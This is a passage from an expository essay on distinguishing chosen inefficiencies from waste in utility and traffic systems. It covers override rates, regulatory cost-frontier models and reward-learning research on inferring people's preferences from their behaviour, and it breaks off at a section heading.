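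A high override rate is therefore more informative than a low one. If many people override despite the effort, something about the adjustment is probably wrong for them, at least at that moment. A low rate can mean that people are satisfied, but also that they are busy or unaware, or that annoyed customers have already left. To find out which, a company could reverse the default for a random group of customers. If about as many of them chose the adjustment as had previously kept it, the low rate would be good evidence that people prefer it.

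### Systems without a free override

Some designs give customers no free override, so they need another source of legitimacy. While drafting California's 2008 building standards, the state's energy commission proposed requiring new and substantially altered buildings to have thermostats that power companies could adjust by radio. Occupants could have overridden adjustments made because of high prices, but not those made in an emergency. The commission withdrew the requirement after a public outcry in January 2008.

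California's building code has since specified an "occupant controlled smart thermostat", which can respond to a power company's signal but lets the occupant change the setting at any time, including during an event. Some commercial thermostats can still block overrides. One of the two brands that Bourg and colleagues tested had this feature, though the researchers left it switched off. Californians could object to such a lock in 2008 before anyone installed it because it was a public proposal, whereas Xcel's customers learned of theirs from a message on their thermostats.

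Since 1 January 2024, rules under section 14a of Germany's Energy Industry Act have made remote control compulsory for new heat pumps, private car chargers, air conditioners and batteries that draw more than 4.2 kilowatts. A local network operator can no longer refuse or delay connecting such a device because it might overload the cables. In return, the operator may temporarily limit the device's power when an overload threatens, though not below 4.2 kilowatts for a single device. The owner pays lower network charges and has no right to override the limit. The rest of the household's electricity is unaffected, and older devices that were never under remote control are exempt.

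A car charging at 4.2 kilowatts for two hours still gains enough energy to drive about 45 kilometres. German owners can therefore work out the worst case before they buy a charger, which Talarico could not do when he tried to adjust his thermostat. They have less control than an Xcel customer has on an ordinary day, but the limits of the operator's power are public and apply to everyone. The rule's claim to public consent rests on the legislation and on the regulator's procedure for setting the details, since a charger's compliance doesn't show that its owner likes the rule. Anyone who objects has to do so through the legislature or the regulator.

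### Opting out of something shared

An override protects a customer only if its result can apply to that customer alone. A household that refuses a thermostat adjustment gets the temperature it wants, whatever its neighbours do. No individual in District B can opt out of a shorter crossing time, because everyone who uses the crossing shares one signal.

Something similar can happen with electricity. Suppose 50 households live around a courtyard and each has a heat pump with a noisy outdoor fan. A controller runs the pumps at night, when power is cheap, and saves each household $1 a night. A quiet night is worth $3 to each household, and each pump that stops removes one-fiftieth of the noise. A household that overrides the controller loses $1 and gains only 6 cents' worth of quiet, because the other 49 fans are still running. So no household overrides it, although each would be $2 better off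 if all the pumps stopped.

Making the override easier would not solve this problem. Even if it took no time and everyone knew how to do it, each household would still do better by leaving its pump on. The residents would have to decide together, for instance by agreeing that no pump may run between eleven and six, and someone would have to give the controller that rule as a constraint.

The same reasoning can count against individual overrides. Avoiding a blackout is also a shared benefit, and a customer who overrides during a shortage keeps a cool house while relying on others to put up with the heat. Xcel could have used this argument to justify its lock, and the courtyard's residents would need it against a neighbour who insisted on running a pump all night. In both cases the argument depends on a decision the group has actually made. The courtyard's override records aren't evidence of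 one, because they show that none of the 50 households ever objected to the noise.

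## Separating noise, waste and choice in records of cost and use

Override records cover individual customers, but an operator can also look at records for a whole place over time, such as how long its signals hold traffic or how much it spends on delivering water. Regulators of electricity, gas and water networks have compared records like these for decades, because they have to decide how much of a local monopoly's spending its customers should pay for. Their statistical methods remove noise well, but can separate waste from choice only under assumptions that the records can't confirm.

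### How many weeks it takes to rule out noise

Suppose an operator compares District B's crossing with similar crossings elsewhere, and in the first week B's drivers wait ten seconds longer than average. Some of that may be a stable feature of the district, and some may be the result of a burst water main or a faulty detector. How much of the ten seconds to believe depends on two variances. One, written τ², measures how much crossings differ from each other in the long run. The other, σ², measures how much a single crossing varies from week to week by chance. After T weeks, the best estimate of a place's stable difference is:

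estimate = average departure × τ² ÷ (τ² + σ² ÷ T)

The statistical method called shrinkage pulls each place's figure towards the general average. If stable differences between places have a standard deviation of 4 seconds and weekly errors have one of 8 seconds, their variances are τ² = 16 and σ² = 64.

| Weeks observed | Share of the departure kept | Estimate if the average departure is 10 seconds |
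|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 2.0 seconds |
| 4 | 0.50 | 5.0 seconds |
| 16 | 0.80 | 8.0 seconds |
| 52 | 0.93 | 9.3 seconds |

The operator can work out both variances from its own records. The week-to-week variation at each crossing gives σ². The variance between crossings' four-week averages should be about τ² + σ²/4. Here that variance is 32, and subtracting the 16 that comes from weekly error (σ²/4) leaves 16 for τ².

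The formula assumes that each week's error is independent of the others. Roadworks that last 16 weeks break that assumption because they produce 16 similar errors, which the formula counts as separate evidence. A badly aimed camera produces the same error until someone moves it. A yearly average can also hide a deliberate practice that is rare. If a procession adds 52 seconds of delay in one week of the year, the yearly average rises by one second, and the operator will notice the procession only by comparing the same week in different years.

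A bigger problem is that waste repeats too. Suppose the long green light for the closed factory also adds ten seconds every week. After a year, the formula gives 9.3 seconds for both the factory's signal and District B's. More years of data bring both estimates closer to ten, but they stay equal.

### Noise and inefficiency in a company's costs

A regulator can't compare an electricity network with a local competitor, because there isn't one, so it compares the network with companies elsewhere. One of the main tools for this is stochastic frontier analysis, which economists introduced in 1977. The analyst first estimates a cost frontier, the lowest cost at which a company with a given output and given input prices could operate. Actual cost then departs from the frontier in two ways:

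log of cost = frontier + v + u, where u is never negative

Here v is noise and u is inefficiency. Only their sum, the composed error, appears in the accounts. To separate them, the analyst assumes that their distributions have different shapes. Noise is symmetric, since a mild winter can lower a company's costs as easily as a storm can raise them, but inefficiency can only raise costs. If the composed errors are lopsided, with a long tail of high-cost companies, the analyst attributes the tail to inefficiency.

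Greene (2005), in *Reconsidering heterogeneity in panel data estimators of the stochastic frontier model*, gives the standard formula for estimating one company's u, which mainly applies the same kind of shrinkage as above. Suppose noise has a spread of 5% and inefficiency a spread of 10%. A company 12% above the frontier has an estimated inefficiency of 9.8%. The estimate is never zero, even for a company exactly on the frontier (3.6%) or 5% below it (2.4%), because good luck may have hidden some inefficiency.

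These figures depend on the assumed distributions of noise and inefficiency. In *Stochastic Frontier meets Breakdown Frontier*, Acerenza and Rosas (2026) developed a way to measure how much. If the usual model puts a company's efficiency at 85%, an analyst can ask how wrong the assumed distributions could be before the data no longer support a figure of at least 80%. A larger error in the assumption about noise leaves less room for error in the assumption about inefficiency. They point out that such checks are largely absent from the field, although regulators and researchers have applied the usual model to banks, hospitals and farms for decades.

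### What a lasting difference counts as

Following the same companies for several years ought to help, because noise averages out. It also forces the analyst to decide what the remaining lasting difference means. Economists have given three answers:

| Model | Departure of company i from the frontier in year t | Treatment of a lasting difference |
|---|---|---|
| Older panel models | uᵢ + vᵢₜ | All of it is inefficiency |
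| Greene's "true" effects models | wᵢ + uᵢₜ + vᵢₜ | All of it is legitimate |
| Four-component model | wᵢ + hᵢ + uᵢₜ + vᵢₜ | Part is legitimate (w) and part is inefficiency (h) |

Suppose a company's costs are 12%, 10%, 11%, 9% and 13% above the frontier in five successive years. An older model treats the 11% average as inefficiency and the yearly movement around it as noise. In a "true" effects model, the 11% is a feature of the company, which economists call heterogeneity, and only the yearly movement of a percentage point or two can count as inefficiency.

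Greene began to question the older models while working with the World Health Organization. Its *World Health Report* of 2000 drew on a ranking of health care in 191 countries that counted lasting differences between countries as inefficiency. Readers objected that countries differ in many ways unrelated to how well they run their hospitals. *Fixed and Random Effects in Stochastic Frontier Models* (Greene, 2002), a working paper, gives culture and form of government as examples. It also acknowledges the opposite danger, that a model that allows for such differences will fail to count any inefficiency that stays the same from year to year.

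A referee asked how anyone could tell unmeasured heterogeneity from inefficiency if the model of production was complete. Greene answered that the model may well be incomplete, because a company's technology can have features that nobody measured. That is a good reason not to call every lasting difference waste, but the "true" models don't provide a way to find out which differences are waste. An older model would count both District B's 40 seconds and the factory's long green as inefficiency, while a "true" model would count neither.

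### The same companies under different models

The choice of model can change how much of a regulated company's spending appears to be waste. In *Application of Panel Data Models in Benchmarking Analysis of the Electricity Distribution*, Farsi, Filippini and Greene (2006) applied two older models and one "true" model to data from 59 Swiss electricity distributors from 1988 to 1996. Average efficiency, defined as the lowest feasible cost divided by the actual cost, was 87% and 89% in the older models and 96% in the "true" one. For a company that spends 50 million francs a year, those averages imply roughly 6 million francs of apparent waste under the older models and 2 million under the "true" one.

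The scores of individual companies moved even more. The two older models' scores had a correlation of 0.97 with each other but only about 0.05 with the "true" model's scores, so a company's rank under an older model was almost useless for predicting its rank under the "true" model. The older models rank companies by their lasting differences, while the "true" model ranks them by what is left after removing those differences, though a regulator would call both rankings "efficiency".

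Farsi and colleagues find the "true" model's assumptions more realistic, since a regulated company is under pressure to improve and keeps facing new technical problems, but they concede that the assumptions are "not testable". They recommend using the two kinds of model as rough upper and lower bounds, and advise regulators not to set individual companies' targets directly from the scores. For District B, the bounds would be too wide to be useful, because they would run from no waste to ten seconds per driver, the same range the operator started with.

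Allowing for differences between companies can raise measured inefficiency as well as lower it. Greene compared models using data on 500 American banks from 1996 to 2000. An older model estimated average inefficiency at about 8%, while the two "true" models estimated it at 25% and 30%. The older model treats all year-to-year variation in a bank's results as noise, whereas the "true" models can count part of it as inefficiency.

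More measurement does not always settle the matter. *Efficiency effects of observed and unobserved heterogeneity* (Growitsch, Jamasb and Wetzel, 2012) used 78 geographic and weather variables for 128 Norwegian electricity distributors. Adding these variables changed the average efficiency and the rankings only slightly, but switching from a basic frontier model to a "true" one changed them a lot. The 78 variables evidently did not capture most of what made the companies differ. *Observed and unobserved heterogeneity in stochastic frontier models*, another comparison of electricity distributors, also found that rankings differed clearly depending on how the model allowed for heterogeneity.

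### Splitting the lasting difference in two

Regulators often make allowances for a company in a difficult location, but an allowance may also cover bad management. The four-component model is attractive mainly because it addresses this problem, treating part of a lasting difference between companies as heterogeneity and part as persistent inefficiency. Badunenko and Kumbhakar report in *When, Where and How to Estimate Persistent and Transient Efficiency* that Britain's Office of Rail and Road already examines persistent and transient inefficiency separately, and that the water and energy regulators are interested in separating persistent inefficiency from heterogeneity.

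The model separates persistent inefficiency from legitimate differences between companies in the same way that the 1977 method separates inefficiency from noise. It assumes that legitimate differences follow a symmetric bell curve and that persistent inefficiency follows half of a bell curve, starting at zero. It therefore treats symmetric, lasting differences in cost as legitimate and attributes a long tail of high costs to persistent inefficiency. The basic model has no other way to distinguish the two, since both are constant over time and neither is observed.

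Badunenko and Kumbhakar tested how well this works on artificial data with known efficiencies. They ran 16 scenarios 1,000 times each, with up to 500 companies observed for up to ten years. The correlation between estimated and true persistent efficiency was roughly 0.7 to 0.9 when persistent inefficiency varied five times as much as heterogeneity, and about 0.2 to 0.5 when the two varied equally. When heterogeneity varied five times as much as persistent inefficiency, the correlation was only about 0.1, and larger samples did not raise it. These conditions are favourable because the artificial data followed exactly the distributions that the model assumes. In real data, nobody knows beforehand which scenario applies.

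Chosen inefficiencies are also hard to distinguish from waste, because they can only raise costs under the controller's objective. If 45 of 50 districts keep the shortest safe red light and five choose a longer one, the lasting differences between districts will be skewed toward long delays, a pattern the model attributes to persistent inefficiency. Better data would not correct this, because a four-component model could estimate every district's delay perfectly and still put District B's choice in the same category as the factory's green light.

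Electricity distributors show how mixed that category is. Filippini, Greene and Masiero (2018), in *Persistent and transient productive inefficiency in a regulated industry*, studied 28 distributors in New Zealand from 2000 to 2011. Persistent efficiency averaged 78% in an older model and 88% in the four-component model, and the correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.43. Filippini and colleagues list several reasons why costs persist, including managers' habits, shareholders' preferences, unions' bargaining power and the need to comply with legal rules. A council that requires buried cables to protect a view imposes such a rule. Its residents may be happy to pay for it, but the accounts don't distinguish the extra cost from one caused by a manager's bad habits.

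Analysts can avoid counting a known cause of higher costs as inefficiency by measuring it. Badunenko, Cullmann and Nieswand (2025), in *Integrating renewable energy resources in electricity distribution systems*, matched detailed weather records to the exact territories of 129 Swedish distributors, so that a company in a windy region would not look badly run because of the wind. Even so, they associate persistent inefficiency with differences in "operational environments or managerial capabilities". The first is a reason to leave a company alone, while the second is a reason to replace its managers. Sweden has weather stations throughout the country, but there is no comparable record of what each community values more than lower costs.

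Confusing lasting inefficiency with temporary inefficiency can harm service. In a theoretical model, Filippini and colleagues show that a regulator who expects lasting costs to fall immediately will set targets that are too strict, and that companies may respond by postponing necessary spending, which lowers the quality of service. In New Zealand, where the regulator did not distinguish the two kinds of inefficiency, about 37% of the companies were below the required quality standard in an average year. Filippini and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive because they had no comparable system where the regulator did distinguish them.

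### Waste that even a lover of slack would cut

An alternative is to accept that an organisation may want its extra resources and then ask whether it is overpaying for them. Peter Bogetoft, one of the economists who proposed rational inefficiency, took this approach with Pieter Jan Kerstens in *Distinguishing Useful and Wasteful Slack*. They count spending as wasteful only if the organisation could have had the same output, and the same slack of every kind, for less money. Everything else is rationalizable, meaning that some consistent set of preferences could explain it. Their measure is:

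share of rationalizable costs = (total cost − (C\* − C)) ÷ total cost

C is the lowest cost of producing the output. C\* is the lowest cost of producing it without using more of any input than the organisation actually used.

Suppose an irrigation district can deliver its water with part-time gatekeepers and automatic gates, each of which costs $10,000 a year. Three combinations are just enough to do the job:

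| Gatekeepers | Automatic gates | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | $70,000 |
| 6 | 2 | $80,000 |
| 2 | 8 | $100,000 |

The North district spends $100,000 on five gatekeepers and five gates, which is two gatekeepers and one gate more than the cheapest combination. C and C\* are both $70,000, so the share is 1. North spends $30,000 more than it has to, but it may want extra people on hand when a canal bank gives way.

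The South district also spends $100,000, on seven gatekeepers and three gates. It has too few gates for the cheapest combination overall. The cheapest one it could be using is six gatekeepers and two gates, so C\* is $80,000 and South has one spare of each. It could have had the same spares on top of the cheapest combination overall, with four gatekeepers and five gates, for $90,000. The remaining $10,000 bought neither water nor slack, so South's share is 0.9.

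This standard improves on the frontier models because it can identify some spending as waste without requiring a judgment about what people should want. For example, if batteries can replace Bnei Brak's Sabbath generators for less money, the difference in cost counts as waste.

Bogetoft and Kerstens acknowledge that an organisation can raise its share by buying something it doesn't need. South could go from 0.9 to 1 by buying an unneeded fourth gate, since seven gatekeepers and four gates include the cheapest combination. Extra purchases sometimes make sense, since a hospital with idle doctors may need a few spare nurses before the doctors are any use in an emergency. Usually they don't, so Bogetoft and Kerstens recommend that organisations aim for low total cost as well as a high share.

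### Whether a good score could be luck

A high share may also arise by chance. There are seven ways to spend exactly $100,000 on whole numbers of gatekeepers and gates and still deliver the water, ranging from two gatekeepers and eight gates to eight gatekeepers and two gates. Four of the seven have a share of 1, so a district that chose among them at random would have a 57% chance of getting that score. North's score is therefore weak evidence that it planned anything.

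Bogetoft and Kerstens turn this reasoning into a test. A computer draws thousands of random combinations that cost what the organisation spent and can produce the same output, then calculates the share for each. If at most 5% of them have a share as high as the real combination's, they reject the idea that the organisation chose its slack at random.

The test was applied to 597 Danish manufacturers, with labour and depreciation as the inputs and gross profit as the output. The average share was 0.98. A share of exactly 1 was found for 472 firms, but random choice would have produced about 464, so the count is no evidence of planning. The average was more informative, because random choice would have matched it only 0.2% of the time. Individually, 329 firms did significantly better than chance. For Canadian bank branches, random combinations generally looked more rationalizable than what the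 branches had actually done.

The results support the claim that the Danish firms' slack wasn't random, but not Bogetoft and Kerstens's stronger conclusion that it was mainly useful. Bargaining power could also produce such a pattern, as with the Canadian bank's supervisors, and so could habit. The measure also favours every organisation, because it assumes that any slack bought at the lowest price is slack somebody wanted.

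It also needs a lot of data. An analyst must know the quantities of inputs and outputs and the relevant prices, preferably for several comparable organisations, and there must be at least two inputs or two outputs. Many local differences don't meet that last requirement. District B's crossing uses up only one resource, drivers' time. With one input, there is no mixture to get wrong, so the share is always 1, whether for District B's 40 seconds, the factory's green or a ten-minute red light.

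Regulators also worry that a company could use an allowance for maintenance and protection against future risks to hide poor performance, because both are hard to measure. Bogetoft and Kerstens suggest that a regulator could base a company's permitted revenue on a weighted average of its cost efficiency and its rationalizable share, though they leave the details to later research. An infrastructure operator could do something similar, but the weight would determine how much slack each community may keep, and the operator couldn't derive the right weight from cost records.

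### Evidence from outside the accounts

An operator who has ruled out noise can look for traces that a choice would leave and waste usually would not, such as a sudden change at a political boundary. If crossing times double where one council's territory ends, while the traffic and the age of the residents stay the same, the cause is more likely to be something the councils did than the landscape. But the residents may not have wanted it. Badunenko, Cullmann and colleagues, in *The Effect of Restructuring Electricity Distribution Systems*, examined German distributors between 2006 and 2012 and identified reunification as an influence on persistent efficiency. Companies in the east had gone through a profound restructuring, so a map of efficiency scores could show a break along the old border even if customers on both sides wanted the same service. Similarly, two neighbouring councils may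 have hired contractors whose equipment came with different default timings.

A written decision is more direct evidence of choice, especially if it gives a reason and mentions the cost. It can still mislead, because a council may approve 300 signal timings in one vote without discussing any of them. A document can also state a rule's real purpose but misdescribe its effect. When Sweden's energy regulator compares 144 electricity distributors, it gives them credit for their network stations to compensate companies whose customers are spread out. According to *Paid for Size, Not Hardship*, mainly urban companies, including the three largest, receive more of this credit than the density of their networks would justify. An operator who read only the stated purpose would conclude that the extra credit was a deliberate concession to rural areas.

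Disruptions can test whether people still want a setting. Suppose a power cut erases District B's settings and the signal restarts with a 20-second red. If residents complain until the council restores the 40 seconds, they have shown that they still want it enough to make an effort. Nobody would complain about losing the closed factory's green. But if a technician reloads the last saved file, both the long crossing and the factory's green will return the next morning, whether or not anyone wants them. Even laborious rebuilding may not show that people prefer the inefficient option. Farmers in Nepal rebuild their mud dams every year because they need the water.

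The operator can also create evidence by publishing how much delay District B's setting causes. If residents keep the setting after that, they may have knowingly accepted the delay, or they may have kept the setting only because nobody read the notice, just as most of Sacramento's customers stayed with whichever price plan they were given. Residents who walk everywhere also lose nothing when drivers from other districts wait, so their willingness to keep the setting is weaker evidence than it would be if they were delayed themselves.

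Several signs that an inefficiency was chosen are stronger evidence than one, provided they don't have the same cause. Suppose that 20 of a city's 100 lasting differences are chosen inefficiencies, and that a written decision exists for 12 of those 20 and for 8 of the other 80. A written decision then raises the probability that a difference was chosen from 20% to 60%. Suppose also that, once the cost is public, people keep 90% of the chosen differences and 45% of the others. If the two signs are independent, a difference that has a written decision and survives publication has a 75% probability of having been chosen. But a council that approves timing plans without reading them may ignore the cost report as well. If all eight differences that have a written decision but weren't chosen survive for that reason, the probability is only 57%, slightly below the 60% from the written decision alone.

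## Inferring preferences from behaviour, and when to ask instead

Preferences can show in people's behaviour as well as in council minutes and complaints. Reward learning, a more general approach from machine learning, infers from human behaviour the goal that a machine should pursue. A controller could apply it to years of signal settings, gate openings or pump schedules. It would first need an assumption about how people's choices relate to what they want, and most of the difficulties come from that assumption.

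### The noisy-choice model

Reward learning usually assumes that people tend to choose what is best for them, but not every time:

chance of choosing an option ∝ exp(β × value of the option)

Here exp is the exponential function, and the chances are scaled so that they add up to 1. The number β sets how closely choices follow values. If β is 0, people choose at random, and when β is large, they almost always pick the best option.

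Suppose a village decides every evening whether to run its water pump, and keeps it off for quiet on 88% of evenings. The model gives 88% whenever β times the difference in value is 2. The village might have a weak preference that it follows closely, with a quiet evening worth $1 more than a noisy one and β at 2 per dollar. Or it might have a strong preference that it follows erratically, with a quiet evening worth $10 more and β at 0.2. Observing more evenings would confirm the 88% but wouldn't show which explanation is right. Yet if a controller could save the village another $5 a night by always running the pump, it should do so only in the first case.

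A change in price would distinguish the two villages. If keeping the pump off cost $1 a night more, the village with the weak preference would keep it off on 50% of evenings, and the other on 86%.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats β as a measure of how rational a person is. Economists use the same formula but usually assume that people always choose the best option, and that their choices look random because an observer sees only some of their reasons (Rawat and Rust, 2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). The difference matters for chosen inefficiencies. If the village runs the pump one evening because of a wedding, the economists' reading treats that as a choice made for a reason. A controller built on the first reading will treat it as a lapse, and will discard as error any reason its designers left out.

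The model also requires a list of the options people had. Jeon and colleagues show that this list can be implicit. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the robot can learn that its next action was unwelcome. A controller can learn from a thermostat override in the same way. They warn that a wrong guess about the options can lead to inferring the wrong values. If District B's residents never knew that a 20-second red light was possible, their choice of 40 seconds is not evidence that they preferred it to 20.

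The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. But the data covered only people who were travelling, so they contain no record of how much residents at home along those routes wanted a quiet street.

### Learning from the world as people left it

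Often nobody has recorded past choices, but their results remain. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) proposed learning people's preferences from those results. In its main example, Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase on the way. The vase is intact although Alice has been walking around the room, so she probably took care not to break it.

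Suppose Alice could have crossed the room by four equally short routes, three of which would have broken the vase. If she didn't care about the vase, it had a 25% chance of surviving, and if she cared a lot, it was almost certain to survive. An intact vase is therefore about four times as likely if she cared, and after three crossings it is about 64 times as likely. The carpet provides no such evidence because it looks the same whether or not she walked on it.

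The algorithm generalises this reasoning. It starts with a guess about how much Alice values each feature of the room, such as an unbroken vase. It then uses the noisy-choice model to add up the chances of every sequence of actions, over an assumed number of steps, by which she could have left the room as the robot found it. It adjusts the guessed values to maximise that total. The robot then pursues both the inferred values and its instructions, with a weight that sets the balance between them.

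Shah and colleagues compared this with three simpler robots in small grid worlds. The first only followed its instructions. The second also avoided changing any features of the room, and the third avoided actions that would make other states unreachable, such as breaking something that nobody could repair.

| Test | Instructions only | Avoids any change | Avoids irreversible change | Simulates the past |
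|---|---|---|---|---|
| A vase stands on the way to the door | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| A moving toy train breaks if the robot steps on it | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Alice has been picking apples and gives no instructions | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| The train needs a battery, and the instructions cover it | Succeeds | Partly | Partly | Succeeds |
| The train needs a battery, and the instructions omit it | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
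| A vase stands where Alice never needed to walk | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The robot that avoided any change immediately broke the train to keep it in the same place. The new algorithm did not treat the train's position as evidence about Alice, since the train moved by itself. It also carried on picking apples without instructions, because it found two in a basket that had been empty when Alice started.

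The algorithm failed when a vase was far from Alice's usual path. Her shortest route never went near the vase, so it would have survived whether or not she cared about it. The algorithm gave the vase a value close to zero, and the robot broke it on the way to the door. When Shah and colleagues stopped giving the algorithm Alice's starting point, it considered routes that passed the vase, and the robot avoided breaking it.

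### Applying this to a signal or a canal

An old setting is evidence of a preference only if someone had a real chance to change it. Suppose engineers review a traffic signal once a year and always keep a setting that people want. If they replace half of all unwanted settings at each review, an unwanted one will last ten years about once in a thousand times, so survival is strong evidence that somebody wants it. If they replace only 5% a year, 60% of unwanted settings will last that long. A setting that initially had a 20% chance of being wanted would then have only a 29% chance after surviving ten years.

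The assumed length of Alice's past matters for the same reason. Shah and colleagues found that assuming too few steps left the algorithm unsure what she wanted. With too many, it still learned what to avoid but became worse at inferring tasks, because someone who picks only two apples in 100 steps seems not to want apples much. A controller that assumed residents could have changed a signal every day, when engineers looked at it only once a decade, would conclude that somebody wanted to keep the closed factory's long green light.

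The battery test showed a problem that also applies to canals. Alice used up one of two batteries to keep the train running. The algorithm inferred both that she wanted a working train and that she disliked batteries, because either preference explained the scene almost equally well. A program that simulated the past of a Nepalese canal could similarly infer from the yearly repairs that farmers like mud dams.

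The original algorithm had to consider every possible past, which is feasible only in very small worlds. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) instead trained neural networks to run a simulation backwards and sample plausible pasts. From a single snapshot of a simulated animal balancing on its front leg, their program learned to balance fairly well. For simpler skills, a cruder method that just tried to keep the animal looking like the snapshot could do better. When the skill was making the animal run backwards, the cruder method scored 12,443 from one snapshot and their program scored 5,730, compared with 13,361 for a program that knew the true goal.

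Lindner and colleagues recognised two limits of their algorithm that matter for infrastructure. Bob's room may be messy because he is too busy to clean it, just as a poor town may keep signals it would happily replace. The algorithm also assumes that one person shaped the world it observes, whereas many people with conflicting aims shape a street. A crossing time that residents, shopkeepers and a bus company reached by compromise may be nobody's preferred setting.

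Later researchers have used AI models that can interpret a scene more flexibly. In *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025), a model acting as a robot assistant receives a user's past behaviour, the current instruction and the surroundings, and must choose which preference applies from a list the researchers supply. If "an unhurried crossing" is missing from such a list, the model cannot choose it, however much behaviour it observes.

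### Goals and mistakes that fit the same behaviour

All these methods assume that people are at least roughly good at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can learn without that assumption. They describe a person as a goal and a planner, where the planner is whatever turns the goal into actions, including any biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the actions, and for any goal, some planner would have turned that goal into those actions.

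Each of these explanations fits District B's 40-second red light:

| Goal | Planner |
|---|---|
| Unhurried crossings | Mostly sensible, with some mistakes |
| None | Sets 40 seconds whatever the goal is |
| A 40-second red light for its own sake | Perfectly sensible |
| Hurried crossings | The sensible planner reversed, so that it works against the goal |

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this doesn't help here. They measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate it. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and those in the second and third rows contain almost nothing else, so they are among the simplest possible. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds very little to a program, so the explanation in the fourth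 row is about as simple as the one in the first. The believable explanation probably needs a longer program than those in the second and third rows, because it has to specify people's particular biases.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue for that last step but do not prove it, and their result assumes a reasonable programming language. The rest of their argument is hard to dispute. They even assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation would not help.

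Behaviour leaves preferences ambiguous even when people make no systematic mistakes. A theorem in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes the extent of this ambiguity. Roughly, adding a bonus for arriving in a situation and an equal penalty for leaving it changes no decisions, so observers can't tell from behaviour whether people's values include such bonuses. Rawat and Rust add that two sets of values may fit today's behaviour equally well and still imply different behaviour once conditions change, as they do when a controller takes over. Researchers can often resolve this kind of ambiguity by watching the same person in two sufficiently different environments, or by assuming they know the value of one action in each situation. New environments don't resolve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because an unknown planner can be wrong in the new environment too.

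Deciding whether behaviour reflects a preference or a mistake takes a normative assumption, meaning a judgement about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. People constantly judge each other's goals and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions. An infrastructure operator could assume that residents usually know whether they feel hurried, and that a community doesn't systematically work against its own wishes. Such assumptions sound harmless but can settle a case. Engineers looking at the same records will read District B's long red light as an error if they assume that residents always underestimate delay, or as a choice if they trust the residents.

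### Modelling particular mistakes

A more modest approach is to specify in advance which mistakes people make. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) models two kinds. People can have false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed noodle shop is open, and their preferences can be inconsistent over time. For example, someone might prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days.

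In one example, a walker eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. Under a standard model, these choices imply that the walker prefers doughnuts. The model that allows for inconsistency gives a probability of 0.59 that the walker prefers the café, since temptation on the way there could explain the doughnuts. Evans and colleagues showed similar walks to 120 people, who also rated temptation as the best explanation when the walker set out for the café and stopped for a doughnut. The walker was fictional, so the study tested whether the model's inferences match people's, not whether they identify a real person's preference.

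False beliefs may be the more common problem with infrastructure. Residents might keep a long red light because they wrongly believe the law requires it. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) splits each option's score into the value of what a person is shown and the value they expect to follow. For example, a chess player may choose positions in which she has captured the queen only because she expects them to lead to a win. Scoring her expectations separately lets a program learn that she wants to win, even if she is wrong that capturing the queen will help. The paper's proof assumes that people judge each option by how they imagine the future continuing from it.

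An observer can easily mistake sound choices for biased ones. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) reports a test in which researchers fitted a popular model of human learning to choices made by a program that updated its beliefs perfectly. The fitted model showed the same positivity and confirmation biases that psychologists had found in people, so some of those biases in people may come from the model.

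Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, proved a related limit for someone who repeatedly chooses between options that succeed or fail. Suppose this person recognises 80% of successes and mistakes 20% of failures for successes. An option that works 90% of the time will seem to work 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time. The person will then behave exactly as someone with perfect perception would if the option worked 74% of the time, so an observer who sees only actions can do no better than guess which of the two people they are watching.

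An observer can sometimes detect a bias by intervening. If the chosen option is made to fail repeatedly, an unbiased person gives up on it, while someone with a strong confirmation bias explains the failures away and persists. This test works for biases that depend on what a person already believes, but it can fail for a fixed misperception like the one above. A city can't make a crossing fail repeatedly to see whether pensioners keep using it. It could at most try a safe but less popular setting for a month.

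### Pooling people who want different things

A controller that learns from a whole city has to combine the preferences of people who want different things. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) examines what happens when designers ignore those differences, as standard methods for training AI on human comparisons do. Suppose a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries have a higher average value than medium ones, but the standard method narrowly favours medium ones because it ranks options by how often they win a comparison (a Borda count) and takes too little account of how strongly people prefer them.

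The ranking also depends on which alternatives people happened to see. Shirali and colleagues tested this on a Pew survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle, with four answers from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The top answer was "not at all likely" when ranked by average value, but the third answer when ranked by Borda count. A modest shift in the assumed mix of alternatives changed the Borda count's top answer.

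They also proved that nobody can recover the average value from anonymous comparisons, however many there are. If an operator pooled answers from a district that wants 20 seconds and one that wants 40, it could settle on 30, which suits neither. It would not be able to detect the problem from its data.

Pooling does less harm where everyone agrees. According to *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026), if every group regards an unsafe outcome as far worse than anything else at stake, a program trained on pooled comparisons still learns to rank safe behaviour above unsafe. City-wide data may therefore be adequate for learning a shared safety limit but unsuitable for learning how long each district wants to hold its traffic.

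*MiCRo* (2025) handles disagreement by modelling the population as a mixture of hidden subgroups, each with its own values. The designers have to choose the number of subgroups. Infrastructure operators have an easier start because they already know which district each signal or canal serves, but they still need a way to handle disagreement within a district.

### Asking people

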